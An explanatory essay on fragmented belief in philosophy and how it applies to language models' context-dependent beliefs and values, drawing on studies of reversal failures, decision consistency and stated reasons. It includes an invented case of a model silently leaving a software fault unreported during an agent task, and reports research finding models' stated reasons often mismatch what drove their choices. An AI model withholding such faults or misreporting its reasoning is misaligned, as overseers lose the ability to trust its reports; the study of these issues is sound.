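# Fragmented belief as a model of how language models' attitudes change with context

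## One body of belief or several

In the philosophy of mind, fragmentation is the view that a person's beliefs form several bodies, each internally consistent and each guiding what the person does in some situations but not others. Philosophers developed it to explain how sensible people can hold contradictory beliefs. The same question now arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their stated beliefs and values can change with the wording of a request or the earlier conversation.

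David Lewis gave a famous example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton, where he taught, ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. A street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south must be at least 50 degrees apart.

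Lewis's explanation was that the three beliefs never operated together. One part of his system of beliefs contained the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were parallel. Different parts were active in different situations. Since no part contained all three beliefs, he never believed their conjunction. When the parts came together, his opinion changed at once, and he concluded that the street and railway both run roughly northeast–southwest. Such a part is a *fragment*, an internally consistent set of beliefs, values or both that guides an agent's behaviour in some situations and not in others.

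Lewis used the example in a paper about logic. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, yet Lewis did not believe everything. Some logicians of the time wanted to weaken the rules of inference so that less would follow from a contradiction. Lewis was inclined to keep the classical rules inside each fragment and to block reasoning that mixes fragments. On his account a statement is true according to someone's beliefs as a whole if it is true according to at least one fragment, so a person can believe A and believe B without believing "A and B". An inference from a single premise is safe because it stays within a fragment, but an inference from two premises may draw on two fragments and reach a conclusion that belongs to neither. Lewis allowed that a stricter rule, which counts only what every fragment contains, is also legitimate. By that rule he believed that the street and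 the railway were parallel but had no opinion about which way either ran, which fits poorly with the fact that he would have told anyone who asked.

### The unified model and what it leaves out

Most formal work on belief starts from a *unified model*, which describes an agent by a single set of beliefs that explains all its belief-guided behaviour. Andy Egan describes three common forms in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. The first uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A belief state is the set of worlds the person has not ruled out, and the person believes whatever is true in all of them. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal call this the classical picture in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*. The second form is a set of propositions that is consistent and contains everything its members entail. The third is a probability function, which gives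 each proposition a degree of belief between 0 and 1 and obeys the laws of probability.

None of these models can represent Lewis's three beliefs together. No possible world makes all three true, so the set of worlds compatible with them is empty. A consistent set of propositions cannot include all three if the person also accepts some elementary geometry. Probabilities cannot represent Lewis's confidence in each belief either. At least one of the three is false in every possible world, so their probabilities add up to at most 2. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the first two can be at most 20 per cent sure of the third.

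Lewis's change of opinion between the street and the train doesn't look like learning. A defender of the unified model might say that he simply changed his mind, and Egan grants that the model describes a person at a single time and that a person can move from one state to another by learning. But boarding the train taught Lewis nothing about compass directions, and his opinion changed back on the walk home. Even while he stood on Nassau Street, it was already true that he would have given the other answer on the train.

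The more attractive repair keeps one body of belief but lets it be inconsistent. A theorist could fit all three beliefs into one state by permitting incoherent probabilities, putting contradictory propositions into the set, or adding impossible worlds in which some contradictions are true. Egan replies by filling in the story with the behaviour that leads anyone to ascribe the three beliefs. When Lewis is asked on Nassau Street which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. When he is asked on the train, he points along the track. Wherever he is, he takes the street and the track to be parallel, and he gets from one to the other by setting off at right angles.

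It is hard to say how someone would act if he believed, everywhere and all the time, that Princeton had an impossible layout. A belief leads a person to do what would get him what he wants if the belief were true, and nobody can say what would get him to the station if a contradiction were true. He might give up or choose directions at random. Lewis instead acted in one place like a man with a clear and consistent picture of the town, and in another place like a man with a different but equally clear and consistent picture. A single inconsistent state would be the same in both places, so it gives no reason to expect a different orderly pattern in each. Egan concludes that the problem comes from the assumption that a person's beliefs form a single body, and that dropping the demand for consistency doesn't solve it.

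Adding a rule to the inconsistent state that specifies which of its contents are in use on the street and which on the train would fit the behaviour, but it would also turn the account into a fragmentationist one. Fragmentationists use "fragment" to mean a consistent selection of beliefs together with a rule for when it is in use.

The difficulty can arise even without contradictory beliefs. Egan imagines Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. When someone asks her the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. When someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Both questions call for the same information, but in the model a high degree of belief that the name was Gretl would explain only her second answer, and a low one only her first. In another of his cases, which a friend told him as a true story, a power cut stops a film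 on television, and the viewer goes upstairs to check his email on a desktop computer that uses the same power supply. When it won't start, he slaps his forehead, because he knew that computers need electricity but hadn't applied that knowledge. Lucille's case is more relevant to language models because only the wording of the question changes between her two answers.

### From the map to the atlas

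Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, described belief as a map by which we steer. This comparison suits the unified model, in which a person has one map and plans every journey on it. Seth Yalcin, in 2018 work that Egan takes up, proposed an atlas instead, from which the believer selects a map for the occasion. Lewis uses one map on Nassau Street and another beside the tracks, and each describes a way the town could be. Formally, Egan replaces the single set of possible worlds with a collection of sets. One set contains only worlds in which the street and railway both run east–west, and the other only worlds in which both run north–south. The street and railway are parallel in both sets, so Lewis relies on that belief whichever map he uses.

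The maps alone do not determine how Lewis will behave. Someone else could have the same two maps but use them in the opposite situations, consulting the north–south map on the street. A full description of an agent therefore has to cover its *overall state*, meaning all of its fragments and when each one is in use. Philosophers have proposed several ways to record when fragments are in use, including the access table, which lists the information available to the agent in each type of situation.

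The idea has more than one source. Aaron Norby's critique, *Against fragmentation*, lists Lewis's paper and Robert Stalnaker's 1984 work among the proposals for compartmentalised belief, along with later ones by Donald Davidson and Egan. Hana Möller Kalpak, in the abstract of a talk on delusions, traces it to Stalnaker and to Christopher Cherniak's 1986 work, and describes belief systems whose compartments need not agree or all be accessible at once. Lewis and Stalnaker also had a motive that came from their formalism. Both modelled belief with possible worlds and rejected impossible ones, so they could not represent inconsistent beliefs as a single state. A sceptic could suspect that fragments only fix a problem with that formalism. Egan's argument matters partly because it doesn't depend on that motive. It relies on how Lewis behaves, and it works even for a theorist who has no objection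 to impossible worlds.

Stalnaker also defined belief and desire in terms of each other. In a passage quoted in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), he says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, together with one's other beliefs, were true. On this definition, an agent that does one thing in one situation and the contrary in another may have different beliefs in the two situations, or the same beliefs but a different ranking of outcomes. Lewis wanted to find north in both places, so his case involves only a difference in belief.

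### Weights and context

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains for philosophers how these models work. Given "To be or not to", a model might give the highest probability to "be". Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The function's output depends on its *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that developers adjust in two stages of training. They first adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a corpus that often contains trillions of words. They then use sample conversations and human rankings of answers to adjust the weights further,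 until the model follows instructions and favours replies that people judge helpful, honest and harmless.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its *context* varies. The context is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output, including instructions and earlier conversation. Users often see only part of it. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) gives the example of a chatbot whose operator puts a few lines that users don't see before every question, introducing a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable assistant. Those lines make a helpful answer the likely continuation. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a corresponding distinction inside the network between the lasting weights and the activations, which are temporary patterns of activity produced as the model processes a particular text. A model can pick up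 a fact or a style from its context and use it for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights without it. One run of a model on one context is an *instance*, and a popular model has a great many instances running at once.

The same weights can give conflicting answers because the probability of the next token depends on both the weights and the context. Two framings of a question are different inputs, and nothing in the form of the function forces the two outputs to agree. The training text doesn't force agreement either, since people who disagree about nearly everything wrote it and much of it is fiction. Shanahan points out that a model uses the same operation to complete a sentence about the first person on the Moon and one about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. Contexts that resemble a novel, a legal brief or a quarrel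 each make different continuations likely. A model can also contradict itself on two runs of an identical context, because software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so only a difference that persists over many runs is evidence that the context caused it.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) controlled for chance in a pilot experiment by using 995 questions that one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had answered correctly in all 30 independent attempts. When interfering material was added to the context, with the weights unchanged, accuracy on those questions fell from 100 per cent to 33.8 per cent. A perfect record on a plain question therefore doesn't show that the model holds an opinion that will guide it in every context. However, accuracy could have fallen either because the model switched to a different body of belief or because it treated the interfering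 text as evidence and trusted it too much.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Anyone who asks whether a model's beliefs are one body or several assumes that models have states enough like beliefs and values for the question to arise. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the part of this assumption that concerns representation. They argue that language models have internal states that carry information about the world and help cause the output. One of their main examples is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. For full beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein also require stable dispositions to act, and they call the evidence for these inconclusive. Shanahan's 2022 paper is the classic statement of doubt. He wrote that a bare model predicts sequences,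 and that even a simple chatbot built on it does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it cannot check its words against a world it shares with us. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he clarified that he was questioning when the word "belief" is apt and had never meant to deny that such systems could have beliefs. He added that less caution is needed as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. Many current systems have vision and tools, so by his own reasoning his doubt applies less to them than to the chatbots of 2022.

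Shifting answers do not by themselves show that a model lacks beliefs. Millière and Buckner report the worry that a model whose answers shift from prompt to prompt has no stable belief-like states. But Lewis's answers about Princeton also shifted with his surroundings, and nobody concludes that he had no beliefs about it, because his behaviour in each place was coherent. For a model, the relevant evidence is whether its answers are coherent within a type of situation and how far that coherence extends.

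Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have run the most direct test of this so far, and it is in effect a test of the unified model. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For every case they put 16 different prompts to the model. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tried to account for all 16 responses with one number per case, z, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j their equation is

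logit Pr(yes to j | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and β_j is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is as likely as not to say yes when logit(z) equals −α_j/β_j, and this point is its decision threshold for that prompt.

Some sets of prompts differed in wording but agreed in substance. One prompt told the model to act if the event was at least 33.3 per cent likely. Another said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. A third offered a bet that gains two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't. All three set a threshold of one third for anyone who simply maximises expected value. The most capable models treated them almost alike. For highly capable models, the single number predicted responses that Smolin and Wilder had held back, ranking pairs of cases correctly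 about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models did worse, and their thresholds changed with the framing. Many were less willing to say yes when the decision was framed as a bet.

Conflicting answers need not come from conflicting beliefs. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even a weaker model may be drawing on one degree of belief and converting it into action differently under each framing. The unified model of belief fits capable language models fairly well when they make factual judgements, so fragmentation should not be presumed there. However, the 16 prompts varied the question and left the rest of the context much the same. Three of them asked how likely the event was, and twelve set a probability threshold, the terms of a bet or the penalties for errors. Only one decision in each domain left the model to weigh the outcomes for itself, so the experiment gives little evidence about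 what a model ranks as better or worse. Even the factual beliefs varied with context when the models first reasoned in writing. In a further experiment with two models, about half the variation in the probabilities they reported for a given case depended on which passage of their own reasoning came before the question. This raises the question of whether such beliefs belong to the weights or to an instance.

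### A change of fragment or one inconsistent attitude

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines belief shift in a way that fits all these cases. A shift has occurred if, after some context has built up, a model gives different probabilities to the possible answers to a question, or chooses different actions, than it would with no prior context. The definition covers both deliberate persuasion and the mere reading of documents, and it makes no assumption about what underlies the shift.

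The fragmentation model extends fairly easily to values. Suppose that a model, when asked outright, ranks telling a patient the truth above sparing his feelings, but reverses the ranking after a long conversation in the role of a consoling friend, though its beliefs about the patient haven't changed. The reversal might come from a *value fragment*, a fragment that differs from the agent's others in what it ranks as better or worse. If so, based roughly on Egan's argument, we would expect the model's priorities to be stable and coherent within each setting but different between the two. A single inconsistent attitude would more likely show up as wavering in both settings.

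In Lewis's Princeton example, the railway has one direction, so at least one of his two answers had to be wrong. But there may be no single correct ranking of honesty and comfort for every setting, and a perfectly consistent agent might hold a single view on which the order depends on who is speaking to whom. A language model may also have no ranking at all and merely continue each conversation in the way such conversations usually go. This leaves open whether, when a context shifts what a model values, one fragment has taken over from another or a single attitude, perhaps an inconsistent one, has produced a different answer.

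## How a divided state is written down

Comparing these explanations requires a way to write down an overall state in which both beliefs and values can vary. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo provide one, called the access table, in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019). They introduce it with the reverse phone book, which computer hackers prized in the early 1980s because it listed people by number instead of by name. A hacker who wanted to trick information out of whoever had a certain number would look up the person's name, then call and use it to gain their confidence. An ordinary phone book has exactly the same listings, but it makes a different question easy to answer, so he would have had to search hundreds of pages to find the name.

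### Jack and his neighbour

Human memory works like this too. Elga and Rayo imagine Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden in flat 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. When asked who lives in 23-H, he mutters that he knows this, but he can't recall the name. He could therefore write the flat number on a letter to her, but he couldn't call her name through the door.

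As with Lucille and the name of the von Trapp child, neither belief nor ignorance would explain both of Jack's responses, so Elga and Rayo record what is available to him for each purpose. An *elicitation condition* is a type of situation or question relative to which certain information is available to the agent, and each row of an access table pairs one such condition with that information. Jack's table, cut down to two rows, looks like this:

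| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the flat number | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him a flat number and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

If we know what Jack wants, we can use the table to predict what he will do. In each condition, he acts to get what he wants, using only the information in that row. The information can be false, so a table can also describe Lewis's beliefs about Princeton.

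Each row of the table records that Jack can use a piece of information immediately, whether he had it stored in that form or worked it out on the spot. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, who compared an agent's information to a bookseller's stock. A customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller keeps copies in a warehouse or prints one when the order arrives. Because the table doesn't describe how memory works, two creatures with entirely different brains could have the same table, and so could a person and a language model.

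A theorist may still need an access table even if Jack's beliefs are unstable and he has no belief about 23-H until a question gives him one. That view is tempting for language models, which produce nothing until they receive text. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack, before the question, let him answer it so easily. If the reply is that he had a memory which only some questions can turn into a belief, the theorist still has to list those questions, and that list is an access table. For a model, the list would describe what its fixed weights dispose it to do in different contexts.

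### Facts that models learn in one direction

Language models have a failure of recall much like Jack's. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that called for "B is A". They used invented facts about invented celebrities, so that the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. In one set of facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in another the description did, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set had 30 facts, each paraphrased 30 ways. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by training it further on these sentences. Then they asked it about the facts in both directions, with questions it hadn't seen in training.

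For facts it had seen only with the description first, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the correct name for 96.7 per cent of descriptions, but the correct description for only 0.1 per cent of names. For facts it had seen only with the name first, it scored 50.0 per cent from name to description and zero in reverse. The 50.0 per cent score is lower partly because a description is harder than a name to reproduce word for word. Using larger models, adding more paraphrases and adding other facts in both orders did not help.

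Jack feels that he knows the name, and he would presumably recognise it if he heard it. The model showed no sign of even partial recall. When Berglund and colleagues gave it a description from the name-first set, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data.

They also tested GPT-4 on real people, without any fine-tuning. When asked to name a celebrity's parent, it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent and asked for the famous child, it succeeded for only 33 per cent of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have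 trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Early Llama models that had no such training showed the same asymmetry.

The failure largely disappeared when the fact was in the context, and GPT-4 could infer "B is A" when its prompt included "A is B". An access table for such a model therefore needs one row for questions about facts in the context, where both directions work, and a separate row for each direction of a fact the model knows only from training. Small models may have trouble even with facts in the context. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, by giving it a sentence about a father and son and measuring whether it preferred the right name when the question reversed the order. The paper attributes errors on this task to reliance on surface word order and reports that a new architecture reduces them.

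A model's failure to reverse a statement is evidence of limited access only if the reverse follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the task accordingly. If training states that A stands in relation R to B, the test must ask for the inverse relation of B to A. For example, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" supports "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", but swapping the two names would make the sentence false.

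Researchers have since found training methods that overcome this failure. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance on reversed questions by training models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse order, with names and other chosen phrases left intact. They argued that ordinary training would not solve the problem even with trillions of words, because most facts come up rarely and may never appear in both orders.

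It's less clear whether a model trained in this way has one piece of knowledge or two. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used four sets of reversal tests to compare two training methods that hide words and have the model restore them. Models answered reversed questions only if training had explicitly made them predict the item that comes first in the forward sentence. Ordinary training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of [film]" requires a model to predict the film from the name, but never the name from the film. Measurements of the successful models' internals suggested that they stored each fact as two separate entries, one for each direction, and gave little evidence of a single representation that served both.

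In terms of the phone books, such a model seems to own both books rather than a single directory that it can search either way. Its access table would still have the same information in both rows, because the table records only what the model can do. Good performance in both directions therefore doesn't prove that the model has brought its knowledge together internally. These experiments used models trained for the purpose, so we can't infer from them how often a current chatbot would fail as GPT-4 did in 2023.

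The reversal curse involves missing rather than conflicting information. Berglund and colleagues' experiments don't show a model confidently believing one thing about Uriah Hawthorne when asked in one direction and the opposite when asked in the other. The reversal curse is fragmentation of Jack's kind, and explaining Lewis's kind requires rows that can contradict each other.

### Probabilities and values in each row

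In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo replace the information in each row with a probability function. Their example is someone trying to complete an English word that ends in MT. She knows the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but it doesn't come to mind. One function, P₁, applies when the word is salient to her and assigns a high probability to the claim that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T. Another, P₂, applies when the word isn't salient and assigns that claim a low probability, so she leaves the puzzle blank.

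The *fragmented choice rule* then connects the table to action. In elicitation condition c, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility according to P_c, the probability function in that row. In a simple case with a list of possible outcomes s, the expected utility of an act a is

EU_c(a) = Σ P_c(s) · V(a, s)

where V(a, s) is how good the agent considers the result of doing a if s is the case, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. If the table has only one row, this is the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility, so the unified model is a special case of the fragmented one.

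Each of these probability functions must be coherent. Elga and Rayo have a logical argument for using several coherent functions instead of one incoherent function, which adds to Egan's argument from behaviour. Suppose that a single function q assigns a number to every sentence, and that we require it to respect only obvious entailments. If A obviously entails B, then q(A) can't be greater than q(B). A long proof is a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. If q respects every step, then

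q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and so q respects the entailment from the first sentence to the last, however hard the proof was to find. A person with one such function must therefore either violate some obvious entailments or respect every entailment that a chain of obvious steps can establish. Neither is a good description of a sensible person who hasn't yet worked through the proof. With an access table, each step can appear in the row where the person has the relevant sentences in mind, without any single row containing them all. Elga and Rayo model reasoning as a process that spreads such information from row to row.

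Elga and Rayo ascribe a belief when the table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with it, so a wrong answer to one prompt doesn't show that a language model lacks the belief. Lewis was willing to count something as believed if at least one fragment contained it. If we applied his rule to the puzzle solver's probabilities, she would count as confident that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling, because of P₁, and also confident that it isn't, because of P₂. If we required high probability in every row, she would not count as confident of a word that she uses and spells correctly in her letters.

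They mention fragmented values only in a note, where they suggest that each row could hold a pair (P, V), a probability function together with a value function. The rule then uses both entries from the row:

EU_c(a) = Σ P_c(s) · V_c(a, s)

With this change, the table can represent a value fragment, which has the same P as another row but a different V, as well as mixed cases in which both entries differ. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, welcomed the idea but pointed out a drawback. Value functions are "another independently movable part", so there are even more ways to fit a table to whatever an agent does, and a theorist who can add rows without limit can fit any behavior.

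### One failure to report, two explanations

An invented example shows how much depends on this second entry. Suppose a language model finds a software fault. Reporting it takes time and trouble, counted as a loss of 1 unit, and prevents any harm. Leaving it unreported leads to a loss of w units if harm follows, and the model assigns that harm a probability p. The expected loss from silence is p × w, so the model should report the fault when p × w exceeds 1.

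When a user describes the fault in a chat and asks what to do, p is 0.6 and w is 5. The expected cost of silence is 3, and the model recommends reporting. Later the model encounters the same fault in an agent task, where it works through a programming job by itself with the help of software tools, and it says nothing. Either of two rows would explain its silence:

| Condition | p | w | p × w | Result |
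|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | Reports the fault |
| Agent task, with a belief fragment | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | Leaves it unreported |
| Agent task, with a value fragment | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | Leaves it unreported |

With the belief fragment, the model cares about the harm as much as it did in the chat but thinks it unlikely. With the value fragment, it thinks the harm is just as likely as it did in the chat but cares about it less. An observer who sees only that the model didn't report the fault can't tell which description is right.

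The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour, because better information would fix the problem with the belief fragment but not with the value fragment. Suppose that during the agent task the user gives the model conclusive evidence that harm will follow, so p rises to 1. With the belief fragment, the expected loss from silence rises to 5 and the model reports the fault. With the value fragment, it rises only to 1, the same as the loss from reporting, so the model still has no reason to prefer a report.

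Asking the model how likely the harm is creates a new elicitation condition. The model might answer 0.6, as it would in a chat, even though 0.1 was guiding its work a moment earlier. A safer test is to vary the evidence and the stakes separately while the model carries on with the task, and see which changes affect what it does. A single choice shows only that p × w is below 1, and many other pairs of values meet that condition, including p = 0.3 with w = 2. Smolin and Wilder could estimate a model's degree of belief from its decisions partly because most of their prompts stated the stakes or the threshold outright, so the model didn't have to supply its own.

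Under the fragmented choice rule, the silent model acts rationally in both versions of the story, because silence is the best option given the probabilities and values in use. Egan thinks this rule leaves out an important way to go wrong. In his example, someone eats a piece of cake because only his values about deliciousness, and not those about health, are active when he decides. He makes the best choice by those values, but they were the wrong ones to use. The same can happen with beliefs, as when someone keeps working because he isn't thinking of his promise to pick up the children from school.

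In the invented example, evidence about similar faults could show that 0.1 was too low, but it could not by itself show that w should be 5 rather than 1. A critic who calls the value fragment a mistake needs a further standard, such as the values the model's developers intended or those the model endorses in other settings.

### Two fragments at work together

So far each situation has used a single row of the table, but some situations seem to need two. In a case that Egan adapts from Stalnaker, a chess player called Ron plays an expert game in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Sound beliefs about strategy explain his moves, and bad ones explain his advice. A rule that assigned one fragment to the common room would get either his moves or his advice wrong, so the table has to specify the kind of behaviour as well as the surroundings.

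Elga and Rayo allow for this by letting elicitation conditions differ in how the person responds. They describe a patient with visual agnosia, an impairment in recognising what one sees, who can't say what angle a diagonal slot is at or turn a card to match it. But when asked to put the card in the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out. The angle is available to her for inserting the card but not for reporting.

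The information cyclists use to steer can contradict the information they use to give instructions. To turn right, competent cyclists typically begin by steering left, yet most would tell a learner to steer right. The cyclist's row for giving instructions contains a mistake, rather than being empty like the patient's row for reporting the angle.

A language model can make a decision and explain it in a single reply. The context changes between the two, because it includes the decision by the time the model explains it, but the user's prompt stays the same. If different information guides the two parts of the reply, someone looking for a trigger in the prompt would miss the division.

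Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well models' stated reasons match the priorities their choices reveal. They gave models pairs of options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one set, the options were drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the aim was the best outcome for patients over five years. The other sets concerned public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most, in a reply as short as "A. Safety."

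There were four families of models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each tested with and without extended reasoning. For every model, setting and theme, Freedman and Toni used the choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight each attribute carried. Their equation is

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

where Pr(A) is the probability of choosing option A, each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on an attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute. The product of β and d measures how strongly the attribute favours A. The attribute that contributes most to the option the equation predicts is the inferred driver of the choice.

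On 100 new problems per theme, the equations predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices, better than a rule that gave every attribute equal weight. The models clearly had some fairly stable priorities, but the attribute they named matched the one inferred to have driven the choice in only 61.0 per cent of cases. When a fresh instance rated how decisive each attribute was, its top-rated attribute matched about as often, in 61.3 per cent of cases. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

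Some of the mismatches involved contributions of nearly equal size. If efficacy contributes only slightly more than safety, naming safety is hardly a failure of self-knowledge. When the comparison was based on the option the model chose, Freedman and Toni found 42.0 per cent disagreement in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and 11.0 per cent where they were furthest apart.

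An intervention gives better evidence that the inferred driver mattered. In 314 cases where the inferred driver differed from the stated reason, the researchers removed one attribute's ratings from the problem. Removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, while removing the attribute the model named changed it in 36.0 per cent. The equation was usually a better guide than the model's own account in these cases, though the stated reason often mattered too.

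As in Ron's case, the information behind the model's choice is only partly available for explaining it. But Ron's bad advice consistently follows one picture of chess. To show the same division in a language model, researchers would need to find that its stated reasons follow their own stable ranking, different from the one behind its choices. Freedman and Toni's results point more towards partial access to a single set of priorities. Across repeated and reordered versions of the same problem, the stated attributes agreed with each other less often than the choices did (62.4 against 73.3 per cent). In the setting they examined most closely, where GPT-5-mini chose between drugs, interfering with the attributes that weighed most in its choices also had the largest effect on the reasons it gave. The model is more like the patient with the card than like Ron, except that her report of the angle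 fails entirely, while the model's reports are often right.

The weights in the equation also combine belief and value, as p × w does in the software fault example. A heavy weight on safety could mean that the model expects safety to make a large difference to patients over five years, or that it ranks avoiding harm above the other parts of a good outcome. Freedman and Toni instructed the models to aim for the best outcome but deliberately left them room to interpret what that meant. The models' choices show their priorities, but not whether those priorities come from P or from V.

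## When a difference in answers counts as a fragment

An access table can have any number of rows. Suppose a language model recommends reporting a software fault on Monday and says nothing about the same fault on Tuesday. A theorist can fit this behaviour by writing one row for each day, and could have fitted the opposite behaviour just as well. Critics think fragmentation as a whole has this weakness. The worry is more serious for language models than for people, because a model's answer can change with something as trivial as the order of the options.

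### The triviality objection

Norby's version of the objection depends on what it means for a fragment to be active. Fragmentationists want a law connecting belief with behaviour: if you believe something, you will reason and act as if it were true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But the only account of "active" that Norby can find is that the fragment is guiding your behaviour, which it does when you are disposed to act as if its contents were true. With that definition, the law amounts to the claim that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as if it is true.

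The law would have some content if it listed the circumstances that activate each belief. Psychologists do study such circumstances. For example, someone who can't recall the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". Norby replies that such a list would already let us predict which belief a person will use and when, so fragments would add nothing to the explanation. He also doubts that the list would sort beliefs into separate bodies. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses but not of what she knows about spiders, even though the same memory system handles both. If each memory has its own set of cues, fragments won't match the divisions that psychologists recognise.

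A fragmentationist could settle for a weaker claim, that anyone who believes something will, in some circumstances, act as if it were true. Norby objects that this also holds for states that aren't beliefs. In an example he takes from Stalnaker, someone complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold, but she talks as if it were until the conversation moves on. She has accepted the description without believing it. Chatbots do something similar when users ask for fiction. A model that helps to write a novel about a hollow Moon will write as if the Moon were hollow, and the weaker claim gives us no way to distinguish this from believing that it is.

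### Two ways to limit the rows

Elga and Rayo cite Norby, Hoek, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum for this objection, and agree that a table with very finely divided conditions would only list an agent's dispositions one by one. They reply that a good table's conditions should be fine enough to account for as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. Jack's table does well on both counts, since a single row about going from names to flat numbers covers addressing a letter, answering a question and filling in a blank in an exam.

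Statisticians face the same trade-off when they fit a curve to data. A curve with enough bends will pass through every point, but it usually predicts new points badly, so they prefer a smoother one that misses a few. Elga and Rayo don't specify how to weigh fit against economy. They also leave open whether each agent has one objectively correct table or tables are just tools that theorists should judge by their usefulness.

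Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, treat a fragment as a real data structure in memory that the mind can access independently of the others, not just as a useful description. Aronowitz (2023), in *The Fragmented Mind*, her review of the book that contains both chapters, points out that this removes the problem of triviality. If fragments are real, how many a person has is a matter of fact, and a theorist can't add more to improve the fit.

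Real fragments should also produce effects that a single store of beliefs would not. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence includes a well-known effect in conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, a trainer rings the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog goes back to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again, although it has learned nothing new there. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the dog stored the lesson from the second room in a new fragment and left the old one unchanged.

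Bendaña and Mandelbaum also discuss an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues in which people memorised twenty everyday objects and later learned a second list of objects. Before the second list, the experimenters reminded one group of the first session and brought them back to the same room. The other group had no reminder and learned the second list in a different room with a different experimenter. When the reminded group tried to recall the first list, they included many objects from the second, but they didn't include objects from the first list when recalling the second. The other group made fewer mistakes, equally in both directions. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the reminder reopened the fragment for the first list, so the new objects went into it. If people kept all their beliefs in a single store, there would be no reason to expect errors in only one direction.

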